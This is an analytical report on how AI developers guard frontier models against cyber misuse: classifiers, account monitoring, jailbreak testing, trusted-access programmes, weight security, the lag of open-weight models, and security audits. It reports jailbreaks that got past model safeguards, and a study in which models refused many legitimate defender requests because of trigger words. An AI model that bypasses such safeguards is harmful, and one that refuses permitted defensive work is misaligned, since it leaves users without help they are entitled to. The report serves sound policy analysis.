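Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose a developer has 10 million sessions to check, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier detects 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It will flag 95 malicious sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged sessions will be malicious.

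If a person took 15 minutes to review each flag, reviewing them all would take about 2,500 hours. A second automated stage that examines only the flagged sessions can reduce this work. If it confirmed 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly confirmed 1% of the honest ones, reviewers would have about 186 sessions to read, nearly half of them malicious. This would take less than 50 hours.

| Stage | Malicious sessions flagged | Honest sessions flagged | Malicious share of flags |
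|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| With a second stage that wrongly confirms 1% of honest flags | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| With a second stage that wrongly confirms 20% of honest flags | 86 | 2,000 | 4% |

With the second stage, the system misses about 14 malicious sessions instead of 5. The second stage works this well only if it uses information that the first stage lacked, such as the rest of the conversation. The honest sessions that reach it already looked suspicious, so if it judges them by the same signs, it will confirm many of them as malicious. The last row of the table shows the result if it wrongly confirms one in five.

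The harm from false alarms depends on how the developer responds to them. If an alarm only pauses an answer for a few seconds while another check runs, 10,000 false alarms in 10 million sessions are a small nuisance. If the developer suspended an account after every alarm, about 105 honest users would lose access for each attacker it stopped.

False alarms will not fall evenly on all users. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of 10 million harmless sessions, it would raise 10,000 false alarms. If 100,000 of those sessions were legitimate security work and nearly all the false alarms fell on them, the classifier would interrupt about one in ten security sessions. A developer could therefore report a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and still have a product that security staff find hard to use.

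The figure of 100 malicious sessions is the hardest to replace with a real one, because a developer can count only the attackers it catches and has to guess how many it misses.

### Monitoring accounts and responding

A developer that reviews an account's activity over days or weeks can notice patterns that no single request would show. The Forum gives the example of a user who makes many queries within an hour about increasingly specific exploit techniques. Reviewing activity over time also helps when attackers are rare, because someone who needs 20 sessions to complete an attack gives the classifier 20 chances to flag them, while most honest users will never trigger it twice. The exception is penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own networks and who may trigger it every day.

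When an account passes a certain level of risk, OpenAI may run a deeper automated review, and sometimes a person reads the record. The company can then add monitoring, block more kinds of request, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. It also trained Astra with a stricter setting, which it applies to accounts it considers high risk. In this setting, the model refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally accept. This setting is a sensible response to uncertain evidence, since a wrongly suspected user keeps the account and loses only some kinds of help.

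These controls depend on connecting sessions to one person. The Forum notes that attackers can spread their requests across several accounts, and an attacker who steals an honest company's account inherits its good record. Many people also reach a model through another company's product. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest.

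Privacy commitments also limit monitoring. OpenAI promises some customers that it will not keep their data. Its separate monitor for unintended behaviour cannot link certain requests into one history because they have no lasting conversation identifier. A monitor for misuse would have the same problem.

An account suspension may come too late, because an attacker who already has a working exploit no longer needs the account. The records can still help the developer warn victims and describe the attackers' methods, as Anthropic did after the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Sharing this information with other developers makes it harder for a banned attacker to start again elsewhere. According to the Forum, legal restrictions, privacy and commercial secrecy make such sharing difficult.

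### What the tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute had experts attack the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They took about six hours to find a universal jailbreak, Digital Today reported. It worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in long exchanges where the model acted as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Most criminals would probably need longer than these skilled testers, but a state or a well-funded criminal group could easily pay for a few weeks of such work.

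Attackers are much more likely to get past safeguards if they can try repeatedly. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. A safeguard that stopped 93% of single attempts would give that result if every attempt had the same chance of success and none affected the others. The figure appears alongside results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, so it may not apply exactly to users who misuse a model themselves.

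OpenAI's newer results are better. It used AI systems to write a fixed set of prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of those about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Half the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had learned to recognise them. The comparison still somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI chose prompts meant to defeat its earlier models. Astra did better on the same kind of test in biology, where it refused 98.2% of requests in the most severe category.

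This test covered the model alone, without classifiers or monitoring. OpenAI tested the complete system with automated searches for jailbreaks, one part of which used computing time equal to about 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. Previously reported jailbreaks and variations on them no longer produced working exploits in the test, but the searches found new ones that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it has added protections against these.

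Four private companies also tried to get past Astra's safeguards. OpenAI showed them which layer had blocked each attempt, which an ordinary user would not know. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which required it to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the work well. They may have found weaker ones. OpenAI's own searchers, who could also read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, did find jailbreaks. The companies' failure is therefore only modest evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find from outside.

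The results suggest that Astra is considerably harder to misuse than GPT-5.5 was, but OpenAI designed most of the Astra tests and chose what to publish. A fair comparison would need the same independent team to attack both systems for the same length of time. Comparing companies is even harder, because developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

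Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cyber tests without safeguards, but about equal to it with them. Safeguards had a greater effect on Fable 5. When its classifiers detect cyber work, they pass the request to the weaker Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 scored about the same as that model, according to Anthropic's system card, *Claude Fable 5*. These scores show that the classifiers recognise cyber work in standard tests, but they are weaker evidence that the classifiers can stop users who try to disguise it. Another company had found a jailbreak for Fable 5 by June.

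### When controls refuse defenders

The same controls can leave defenders without help during an attack. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, studied 2,390 requests that students made to an AI while defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a competition. The AI refused 12.2% of the requests outright. It refused 43.8% of those about hardening a system and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs.

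Word choice seems to explain much of the difference. Refusals were 2.72 times as likely when a request contained terms common in attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload". Defenders still got refusals even when they explained that they were defending. Student competitors may phrase requests differently from experienced staff, and newer models may do better. But the pattern suggests that the model had partly learned to refuse requests because they contained certain words, which inconveniences defenders and does little to stop attackers who avoid those words.

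Controls that make a model refuse attackers more reliably can also make it refuse more legitimate users. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its programming tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also wrongly refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI's figures for Astra show how much capability ordinary users lose. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required an exploit to prove that a fault was real with standard access, compared with 92% with trusted access. For attack exercises against a company's own network, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

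OpenAI deliberately blocks most of this work for ordinary users because it cannot tell which of them are defenders. A small company's only IT worker, who has never applied for trusted access, therefore faces nearly the same restrictions as a criminal. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder users more at launch than it ultimately wants.

### When layers help and when they fail together

Since every control misses something, developers use several at once. Suppose a model refuses 91.5% of disguised harmful requests, as Astra did in the fixed test, and a classifier checks the requests it doesn't refuse. If the classifier catches 95% of those, about 1 in 235 of the original requests gets through. But the requests that got past the model may also be the hardest for the classifier to catch. If it catches only half of them, about 1 in 24 gets through, ten times as many.

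Layers therefore add most when they fail for different reasons. In biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. Separate training would help less in cybersecurity when both layers lack the information needed to identify an attacker. If an attacker's request is identical to one an honest administrator would write, the model and the classifier can both classify the text correctly and still let it through. Account monitoring is more useful in these cases because it adds information about the user.

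The layers of safeguards failed together in the GPT-5.5 test. One method worked on all of OpenAI's malicious queries, but it would have failed on some if each safeguard had missed a different set of requests. Layers can also fail together when no single answer is harmful. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes an experiment in which researchers trained open-weight models on harmless answers from well-protected models. The training closed up to 71% of the gap in harmful capability. Refusals and classifiers that look for harmful answers would not have prevented this, because each answer was harmless.

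Another reason to combine controls is that an attacker who finds a jailbreak has to keep using it throughout a long operation, and each use gives monitors another chance to detect it. If the model is hosted, the developer can then fix the weakness for every user. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that developers have no effective way to update the safeguards of an open-weight model after release.

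Rescorla is probably right about sophisticated users, since a state's hackers have the resources to search for a new jailbreak whenever the developer fixes the last one. People with little skill cannot find a jailbreak themselves, but they may not need to. A skilled attacker can publish or sell a universal one, which anyone can then use until the developer discovers and fixes it. How well the controls work against unskilled attackers will therefore depend partly on whether the developer fixes a known weakness in hours or weeks.

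## Whether restricting access works when other models exist

A jailbreak is only useful to someone who can reach the model, so developers can reserve a model's most dangerous abilities for people they have vetted and give everyone else a more restricted version. This can stop an attacker whose requests look exactly like an honest administrator's, because he never gets an account with those abilities. He can still use a model that anyone can download, so the value of the restriction depends largely on how long downloadable models take to catch up.

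### Staged release and trusted access

In a staged release, a developer starts with a few users and admits more as it learns how people use the model and improves the safeguards. The first users might be its own staff and government testers, followed by companies whose software many others depend on, then vetted security professionals, and finally the public. If the developer hosts the model, it can also return to an earlier stage by withdrawing access.

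Under trusted access, a developer admits approved users before the public. Applicants prove their identity, describe their work and accept rules on use, and the developer relaxes some safeguards on their accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI both use tiers. At a lower tier, the furniture distributor's IT staff could get help analysing malware, while a penetration-testing firm at a higher tier could ask for working exploits.

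The restricted and public versions may be the same model underneath. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted users, with different safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anyone who gets past Fable's classifiers could therefore use much of the capability that Anthropic reserves for Mythos users.

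### Protecting the weights

All these arrangements fail if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because the thief's copy runs without the developer's controls.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND set out five security levels, defined by the attackers a company could withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 professionals who attack whatever is easy. A company at level 3 could also resist criminal syndicates and its own disloyal staff. Level 4 covers the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and level 5 their few top-priority operations. RAND recommended keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and letting fewer people access them. It judged that protection against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years.

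Level 3 would keep most criminals from stealing a model. A model that could help cause a catastrophe probably needs more protection, because a state that stole it might use it in a war or lose control of its copy.

A competitor may be able to copy some of a model's ability without stealing the model, by training its own model on the first model's answers. This is called distillation. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic has added defences against illicit distillation of Claude. Distillation copies a model less exactly than theft does, but any customer can attempt it.

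### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the model surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that the company needed better safeguards before a general release. Anthropic instead gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

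Anthropic chose these members for the importance of their software. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies, and required each to meet its security standards first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people.

The government directive that suspended Fable 5 later that month also covered Mythos 5, and losing access frustrated Anthropic's security customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost access, as did any attackers who were using it.

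In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger scheme with three tiers. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Identity or business registration; basic account security |
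| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Also evidence of the team's work, staff background checks and company-controlled devices |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | Also an in-depth review with the US government |

Individuals who apply for Defense Access show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration number and attest that they require a second proof of identity at login. For Red Team Access, a company's own testers can submit a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate as part of their evidence, while an outside testing firm can show a professional accreditation. For much of the rest, Anthropic relies on the applicant's word, including on whether its staff have passed background checks. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense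 applications within two days, which is enough time to confirm that a company exists but not to examine its network.

Anthropic requires programme members to let it keep records of their use, so that its staff can review automated warnings. But some customers are exempt and can use the models for internal work without leaving such records. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support human review of the warnings, so only exempt customers can use the programme there. An auditor could check which exempt customers received access but would have little evidence of what they did with it.

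### What Glasswing's members found and fixed

After a few weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these serious ones and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but agreed with the severity rating for only 1,094. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

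By October the totals were much larger. Partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans had found 5,500, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 were rated high or critical. There were just over 9,300 patches, and the partner data came from only 33 organisations, according to Punto Informatico's Italian report, *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. Anthropic thinks the true number of vulnerabilities is at least five times higher.

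Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is less impressed. Anthropic's public ledger of its findings in open-source software listed only 217 of 37,966 as fixed on 2 November. Garrity writes in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the previous eight weeks. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of the 25 Anthropic reports they assessed and confirmed the other six, all of low severity.

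The ledger's count of 217 fixes is a poor measure of the whole project because Anthropic's partners mostly repair their own software, which the ledger does not cover. The count also understates open-source fixes, since maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. Garrity found 442 published vulnerabilities that he could credit to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

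He also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But there would also be few attacks if Glasswing had worked as intended and maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers found them.

One paper compared 13 American members of Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology companies, which could not join, according to a social media post quoted in Mediafax's Romanian news report *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The members disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected, but only about 40% more when the comparison group was 26 large companies from outside China. The smaller figure is probably fairer, because Chinese companies may disclose flaws differently. Anthropic also chose the members, so they might have improved faster than other companies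 even without joining.

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had a trusted access programme before it released GPT-6 Astra. In August it divided Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue removes the outer layer of checks from OpenAI's general models, but their training still leads them to refuse the riskiest requests. Red adds models trained for security work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports the company's test of advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95%.

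OpenAI checks applicants' identities and the security of their accounts, monitors their use, and has them sign legal statements about that use. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in.

When OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating in September, it limited the model's advanced security features to a small group of testers. The testers included the US government and companies already in the trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name them, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether OpenAI chose the organisations that most needed help.

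OpenAI planned to extend these features to Blue members once it was confident in the safeguards, but it has done so only in part. Under its current rules, OpenAI relaxes Astra's safeguards for Blue users only if their organisation also has Red approval, which individuals cannot apply for. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red approval, and GPT-6 Cyber requires both Red approval and a separate approval.

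According to OpenAI's August announcement, its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find flaws including three critical ones in a popular database and more than 400 in the kernel of an operating system. The announcement names one completed fix, which Google made to its Chrome browser. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI was still reporting them to the software's maintainers when it announced the rating. These examples show that the models are useful for finding flaws, but they don't provide a repair rate to compare with Glasswing's.

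### Getting around the checks

A thief who takes over a vetted account gets its privileges. Anthropic limits the damage by making members of its Defense tier replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. A stolen key could still work for up to a week, and GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, took over AISI's simulated network in about 15 hours. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic no longer accepts API keys in the Defense tier, and it already requires members of the higher tiers to turn them off. OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses, so a stolen key is of little use elsewhere.

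According to Machine Herald (2026), an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos despite Anthropic's restrictions. The account is second-hand and does not explain how the group got in, so it is weak evidence about which check failed.

Insiders are harder to stop because they pass the identity checks legitimately. If a penetration tester with Red Team Access also works for a criminal group, his requests for exploits look like his normal work. Anthropic reduces the number of such people by capping the size of each team and limiting access to the team named in the application. It also requires companies to confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance, but monitoring a test does not reveal whether anyone approved it. A developer could ask for the signed permission and compare it with the addresses an agent attacks, though this would slow urgent work and give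 the developer a list of its customers' weak points.

A reseller could give access to people nobody has vetted. OpenAI bans members from reselling access or building it into products for customers. Anthropic lets some security companies use Claude on a customer's behalf, but only after a separate approval, and the customer receives finished work that the security company's staff have reviewed. Both rules are hard to enforce against a company that lies, because its hidden customers' requests come through an approved account.

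The developers also have a commercial reason to admit more people. OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune. OpenAI tells applicants that a purchase does not guarantee access. An auditor could test that by comparing rejection rates for large and small customers.

### Defenders left outside

Stricter checks keep out more attackers, but they also exclude small defenders. Many defenders were already getting frequent refusals from leading models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs two certified testers, and self-employed testers cannot qualify regardless of skill.

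The Defense tier is much easier to enter. The only IT worker at a small water company could apply with an identity document and might get an answer in two days. He would still have to know the programme exists and find time to use it.

Anthropic's other answer is to give such people the model's results without access to the model. A security product can run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a suggested patch or an alert, so the customer cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes this arrangement and $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software. OpenAI's partners similarly pass on the benefits of its restricted models. This approach suits routine repairs better than emergencies, when staff need to ask questions the product's designers did not foresee.

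### How far behind open-weight models are

Rescorla's objection, that skilled attackers will simply switch to open-weight models, carries more weight the closer those models come to the restricted ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months overall. It combines many benchmarks into one score and measures how long open models take to match an earlier closed model's score. AISI has cited outside estimates of four to eight months for general ability, and Rescorla writes that the best Chinese models have historically trailed by six months to a year. General ability is only a rough guide to hacking ability, since a model can raise its overall score by getting better at mathematics without getting better at hacking.

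AISI therefore tested cyber skills directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI also ran models ten times on The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a simulated company. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. In 2025, AISI had found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier.

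AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence, because it has few of them and a model can stall through poor planning as well as lack of hacking skill. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The models' own safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and AISI asked again. A long run was also cheaper with the open models, at an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either Claude model.

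Later results are mixed. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July, was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive tasks but far behind the leading American models. Barry at Epoch found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch puts the overall lag at about four months, so open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general.

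The testing company Vals found a smaller difference. Mediafax reports that DeepSeek completed 73% of the objectives in two simulated break-ins at $2 to $3 per attempt, while GPT-6 Sol with Daybreak access completed 81% at $17 to $46 per attempt. In the harder exercise, where the model had to move from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek scored 21 out of 31 and GPT-6 Sol scored 27. But any Blue member can use GPT-6 Sol with relaxed safeguards, so Vals compared DeepSeek with a model that OpenAI already shares fairly widely, not its most restricted one.

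All these lags describe past models. A lag of four to seven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview would mean comparable open models between August and November 2026, but AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match that model's unusually large improvement. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A theft of the weights could give attackers Mythos Preview itself at any time.

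### What four to seven months is worth

A single flaw can be patched and its details published within four months. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. By convention, the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch, which brings the total to about two months. If the maintainers have no patch, the finder usually publishes after 90 days, so three of the four months would pass before anyone had a fix to install.

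The difficulty is the number of flaws. The two-week average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, and in May they had patched 75 of the 530 serious ones they knew about. Counting fixes over a longer period gives a better estimate. The table assumes that defenders continue at their pace so far.

| Record | Fixes so far | Fixes in four months | Fixes in seven months | Flaws found |
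|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners' reports and Anthropic's scans | 9,300 in about six months | 6,200 | 10,850 | About 135,000, including 33,000 serious ones |
| Anthropic's public open-source ledger | 217 in about seven months | 124 | 217 | 5,276 published, without duplicates and withdrawn reports |

At the faster pace, defenders who repaired only serious flaws would fix about 19% of them in four months and 33% in seven. If all 9,300 patches date from the first four months, the pace was 50% faster than that, and defenders would fix about half of the serious flaws in seven months. The share could be higher still, because one patch can repair several flaws. Even so, a single delay of this length would leave a large share of the known serious flaws open, and defenders are still finding more.

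Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and each report takes time to check before anyone can write a fix. Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by October because it lacked people to validate them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic now lets maintainers request scans and sort the results themselves, which moves much of the work to people who were already short of time.

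### Whether defenders can use the delay

Supporters of restricted access can reply that defenders don't have to fix everything. A flaw in Firefox or Windows matters more than one in a program with 50 users, and a single repair by the maker can protect millions of machines that install updates automatically. Companies can also fix their own code much faster. Users of Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the public Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies repairing their own software, which means they don't have to wait for volunteer maintainers.

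The delay also gives defenders time for measures that don't require a patch. Within a few months, a company can require a second proof of identity at login, close unused connections and keep better logs. These measures make an intrusion harder even when the attacker uses a flaw that defenders haven't found.

The advantage also continues after an open model catches up with Mythos Preview, because vetted defenders will by then have a newer model and can keep searching for flaws before attackers have equally good tools. This works only if defenders repair flaws about as fast as they find them, and the open-source ledger suggests they do not. Restricted access would be more useful if developers spent more of their money on repairs. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying patches.

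Systems that people rarely update benefit least from a longer delay, because the extra time does not help if no patch is ever installed. For example, a water company may run its pumps on equipment that the manufacturer no longer patches, or that the company can update only by shutting off the water supply.

Faster repairs elsewhere can make such systems less safe. Attackers can use a model to turn a published patch into an exploit for machines that lack it. Thousands of patches from Glasswing and Daybreak would make the distributor that installs them within a week safer, but would leave the water company that installs none with thousands of newly documented weaknesses. The harm could be greatest there, because many people may depend on old equipment that nobody can replace quickly.

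For those systems, the delay is useful because it gives operators time to isolate them. After GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take old systems offline, according to Engadget. A water company could disconnect its pumps from the internet in a few weeks if its staff can operate them on site. But if one engineer looks after 20 pumping stations from a single office, disconnecting them means hiring people to visit each one, and getting the budget approved may alone take more than four months.

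## What existing security audits verify, and where they have failed

A company that applies for Anthropic's Red Team Access can submit a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate as part of its evidence. For either document, an outside auditor examines how the company protects its own systems and data. An audit of misuse controls would instead examine how an AI developer protects third parties from some of the developer's own customers. Anyone designing such an audit will still start from the established ones, and their record shows which parts are worth copying.

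### SOC 2

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced SOC 2 in 2011 for companies that handle other companies' data. Suppose the furniture distributor keeps its orders with an online database company. None of the database company's thousands of customers can inspect its data centre, so it pays an accountant to examine the company once and gives each customer the report.

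The database company first describes its system and controls, and its managers state in writing that the description is accurate. The accountant then gives an opinion. The audit firm A-LIGN's *A Guide to SOC 2 Reporting* explains that a Type 1 report covers whether controls are designed effectively, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operate effectively. A Type 1 opinion applies to a single date, and a Type 2 opinion to a period, often six to twelve months. Only a Type 2 report would therefore reveal that the company had closed departed workers' accounts late.

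The SOC 2 criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. According to arc42's *SOC 2*, they date from 2017, and the AICPA last revised the guidance on applying them in 2022. Baker Tilly, an accounting firm, points out that the criteria specify outcomes and let each company decide how to achieve them. Two companies with very different controls can therefore both get clean reports.

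Salespeople often promise "SOC 2 compliance", a term accountants never use in these examinations, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. The accountant gives an opinion on one described system, and the report is meant only for readers who know enough about that system. The distributor remains responsible for its own risk. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, by the law firm Jackson Lewis, advises customers to check whether the report covers the services they use, when the testing took place and what has changed since.

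The evidence in a Type 2 report can be quite old. If a report covers January to December 2026 and the accountant issues it in February 2027, customers may rely on it until the next one arrives in February 2028. By then, the first report's earliest evidence will be 25 months old. By comparison, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 within about seven months.

### ISO 27001

ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. The organisation chooses which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks to them and selects controls. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and shows whether each is in place. The organisation must justify leaving out any of the 93 reference controls in the current standard's annex.

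For example, the distributor might exclude the controls on software development because it buys all its software. An auditor from a certification body would check that reason and might discover that the warehouse manager had written a stock-keeping program himself. The auditor would also read the risk assessment, interview staff and look at records of the distributor's internal audits. A certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit of part of the system, and they examine the whole system again before renewing the certificate.

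The certificate confirms that the organisation has a working process for finding and treating its risks, but the remaining risk may still be large because the organisation decides how much to accept. Managers can record a serious weakness, explain why they will tolerate it for another year and keep the certificate. The certificate also applies only within its scope, so an AI developer could hold one for its offices and cloud systems even if no auditor had ever examined what criminals do with its models.

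### PCI DSS

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the card companies created, gives a company much less choice. It applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data, and its 12 main requirements contain many detailed rules. For example, a company must install patches for critical vulnerabilities within a month of release, have an approved firm scan its internet-facing systems every three months and commission a penetration test every year. Large merchants usually undergo a yearly assessment by a qualified assessor, who inspects settings, watches procedures and interviews staff. Many smaller merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire.

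Detailed rules make results more consistent, since two assessors who look at the same server should agree on whether it was patched within a month. But fixed rules become outdated. Some attackers in the FBI's ARTEX alert needed less than three hours to gain privileged access, while a company can leave a critical flaw open for 29 days and still meet the deadline. The standard also covers only card data and the systems connected to it, so a retailer can satisfy every requirement and still lose its employees' medical records.

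### Threat-led penetration testing

In threat-led testing, testers imitate a particular attacker. The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Under both, threat intelligence specialists study which groups might attack a bank and how they work, then write scenarios based on them. Testers carry out these scenarios against the live systems the bank depends on. Only a small control team at the bank knows about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to a real intrusion.

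The attack phase of a TIBER-EU test lasts at least 12 weeks. If the testers cannot get in, the control team may give them a "leg-up", such as a working staff account, so that they can also test what happens after entry, including whether the bank detects them. Afterwards, testers and defenders go through the attack together, and the bank draws up a repair plan. Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms selected by regulators to undergo such tests, normally every three years.

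Threat-led penetration tests such as the Bank of England's CBEST do not produce a pass or fail result. The authority confirms only that the test followed the procedure, and the detailed findings stay confidential. The Bank's published summaries of CBEST findings include basic faults such as weak passwords and unpatched systems, at firms that already face close supervision. Testers also can't bribe staff or destroy data, as criminals can.

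Under all four models, the organisation that undergoes the examination normally pays for it. The table compares their other main features.

| Model | Criteria | Main evidence | Usual frequency | What a good result does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Outcomes set by the AICPA; the company chooses its controls | System records, documents, interviews and tests of samples | Every year for Type 2 | That controls still work after the period, or that systems outside the description are secure |
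| ISO 27001 | Requirements for managing risk; the company justifies its choice of controls | Risk assessment, statement of applicability, interviews and records | Three-year certificate with yearly surveillance | That the remaining risk is small |
| PCI DSS | Detailed rules for protecting card data | Settings, scans, penetration tests and observation | Every year, with scans every three months | That the company stays compliant between assessments |
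| CBEST and TIBER-EU | Scenarios based on likely attackers | A record of the attack and the defenders' response | About every three years under EU law; CBEST when regulators ask | That a different attacker would fail |

### How far the AI standards reach misuse

ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the approach of ISO 27001 to organisations that develop or use AI. It requires them to assess the possible consequences of an AI system's foreseeable misuse as well as its intended use. A certification auditor can therefore check that a developer has considered cyberattacks and chosen controls against them. But the standard does not set a capability level at which those controls must be strengthened, or a minimum share of harmful requests that a classifier must catch. Anthropic announced an ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025, more than a year before it judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for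 general release. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic has a process for managing AI risk, but it does not show outsiders how its classifiers would perform against a jailbreak.

SOC 2 has no separate criteria for AI. Baker Tilly writes that the AICPA has not formally incorporated ISO 42001 into SOC 2, but describes how a company can fit AI risks into the existing categories. Most of its suggestions concern data protection, bias and reliable output. Misuse appears in a list of governance risks, and the suggested controls include periodic risk assessments, data access logs and incident response procedures.

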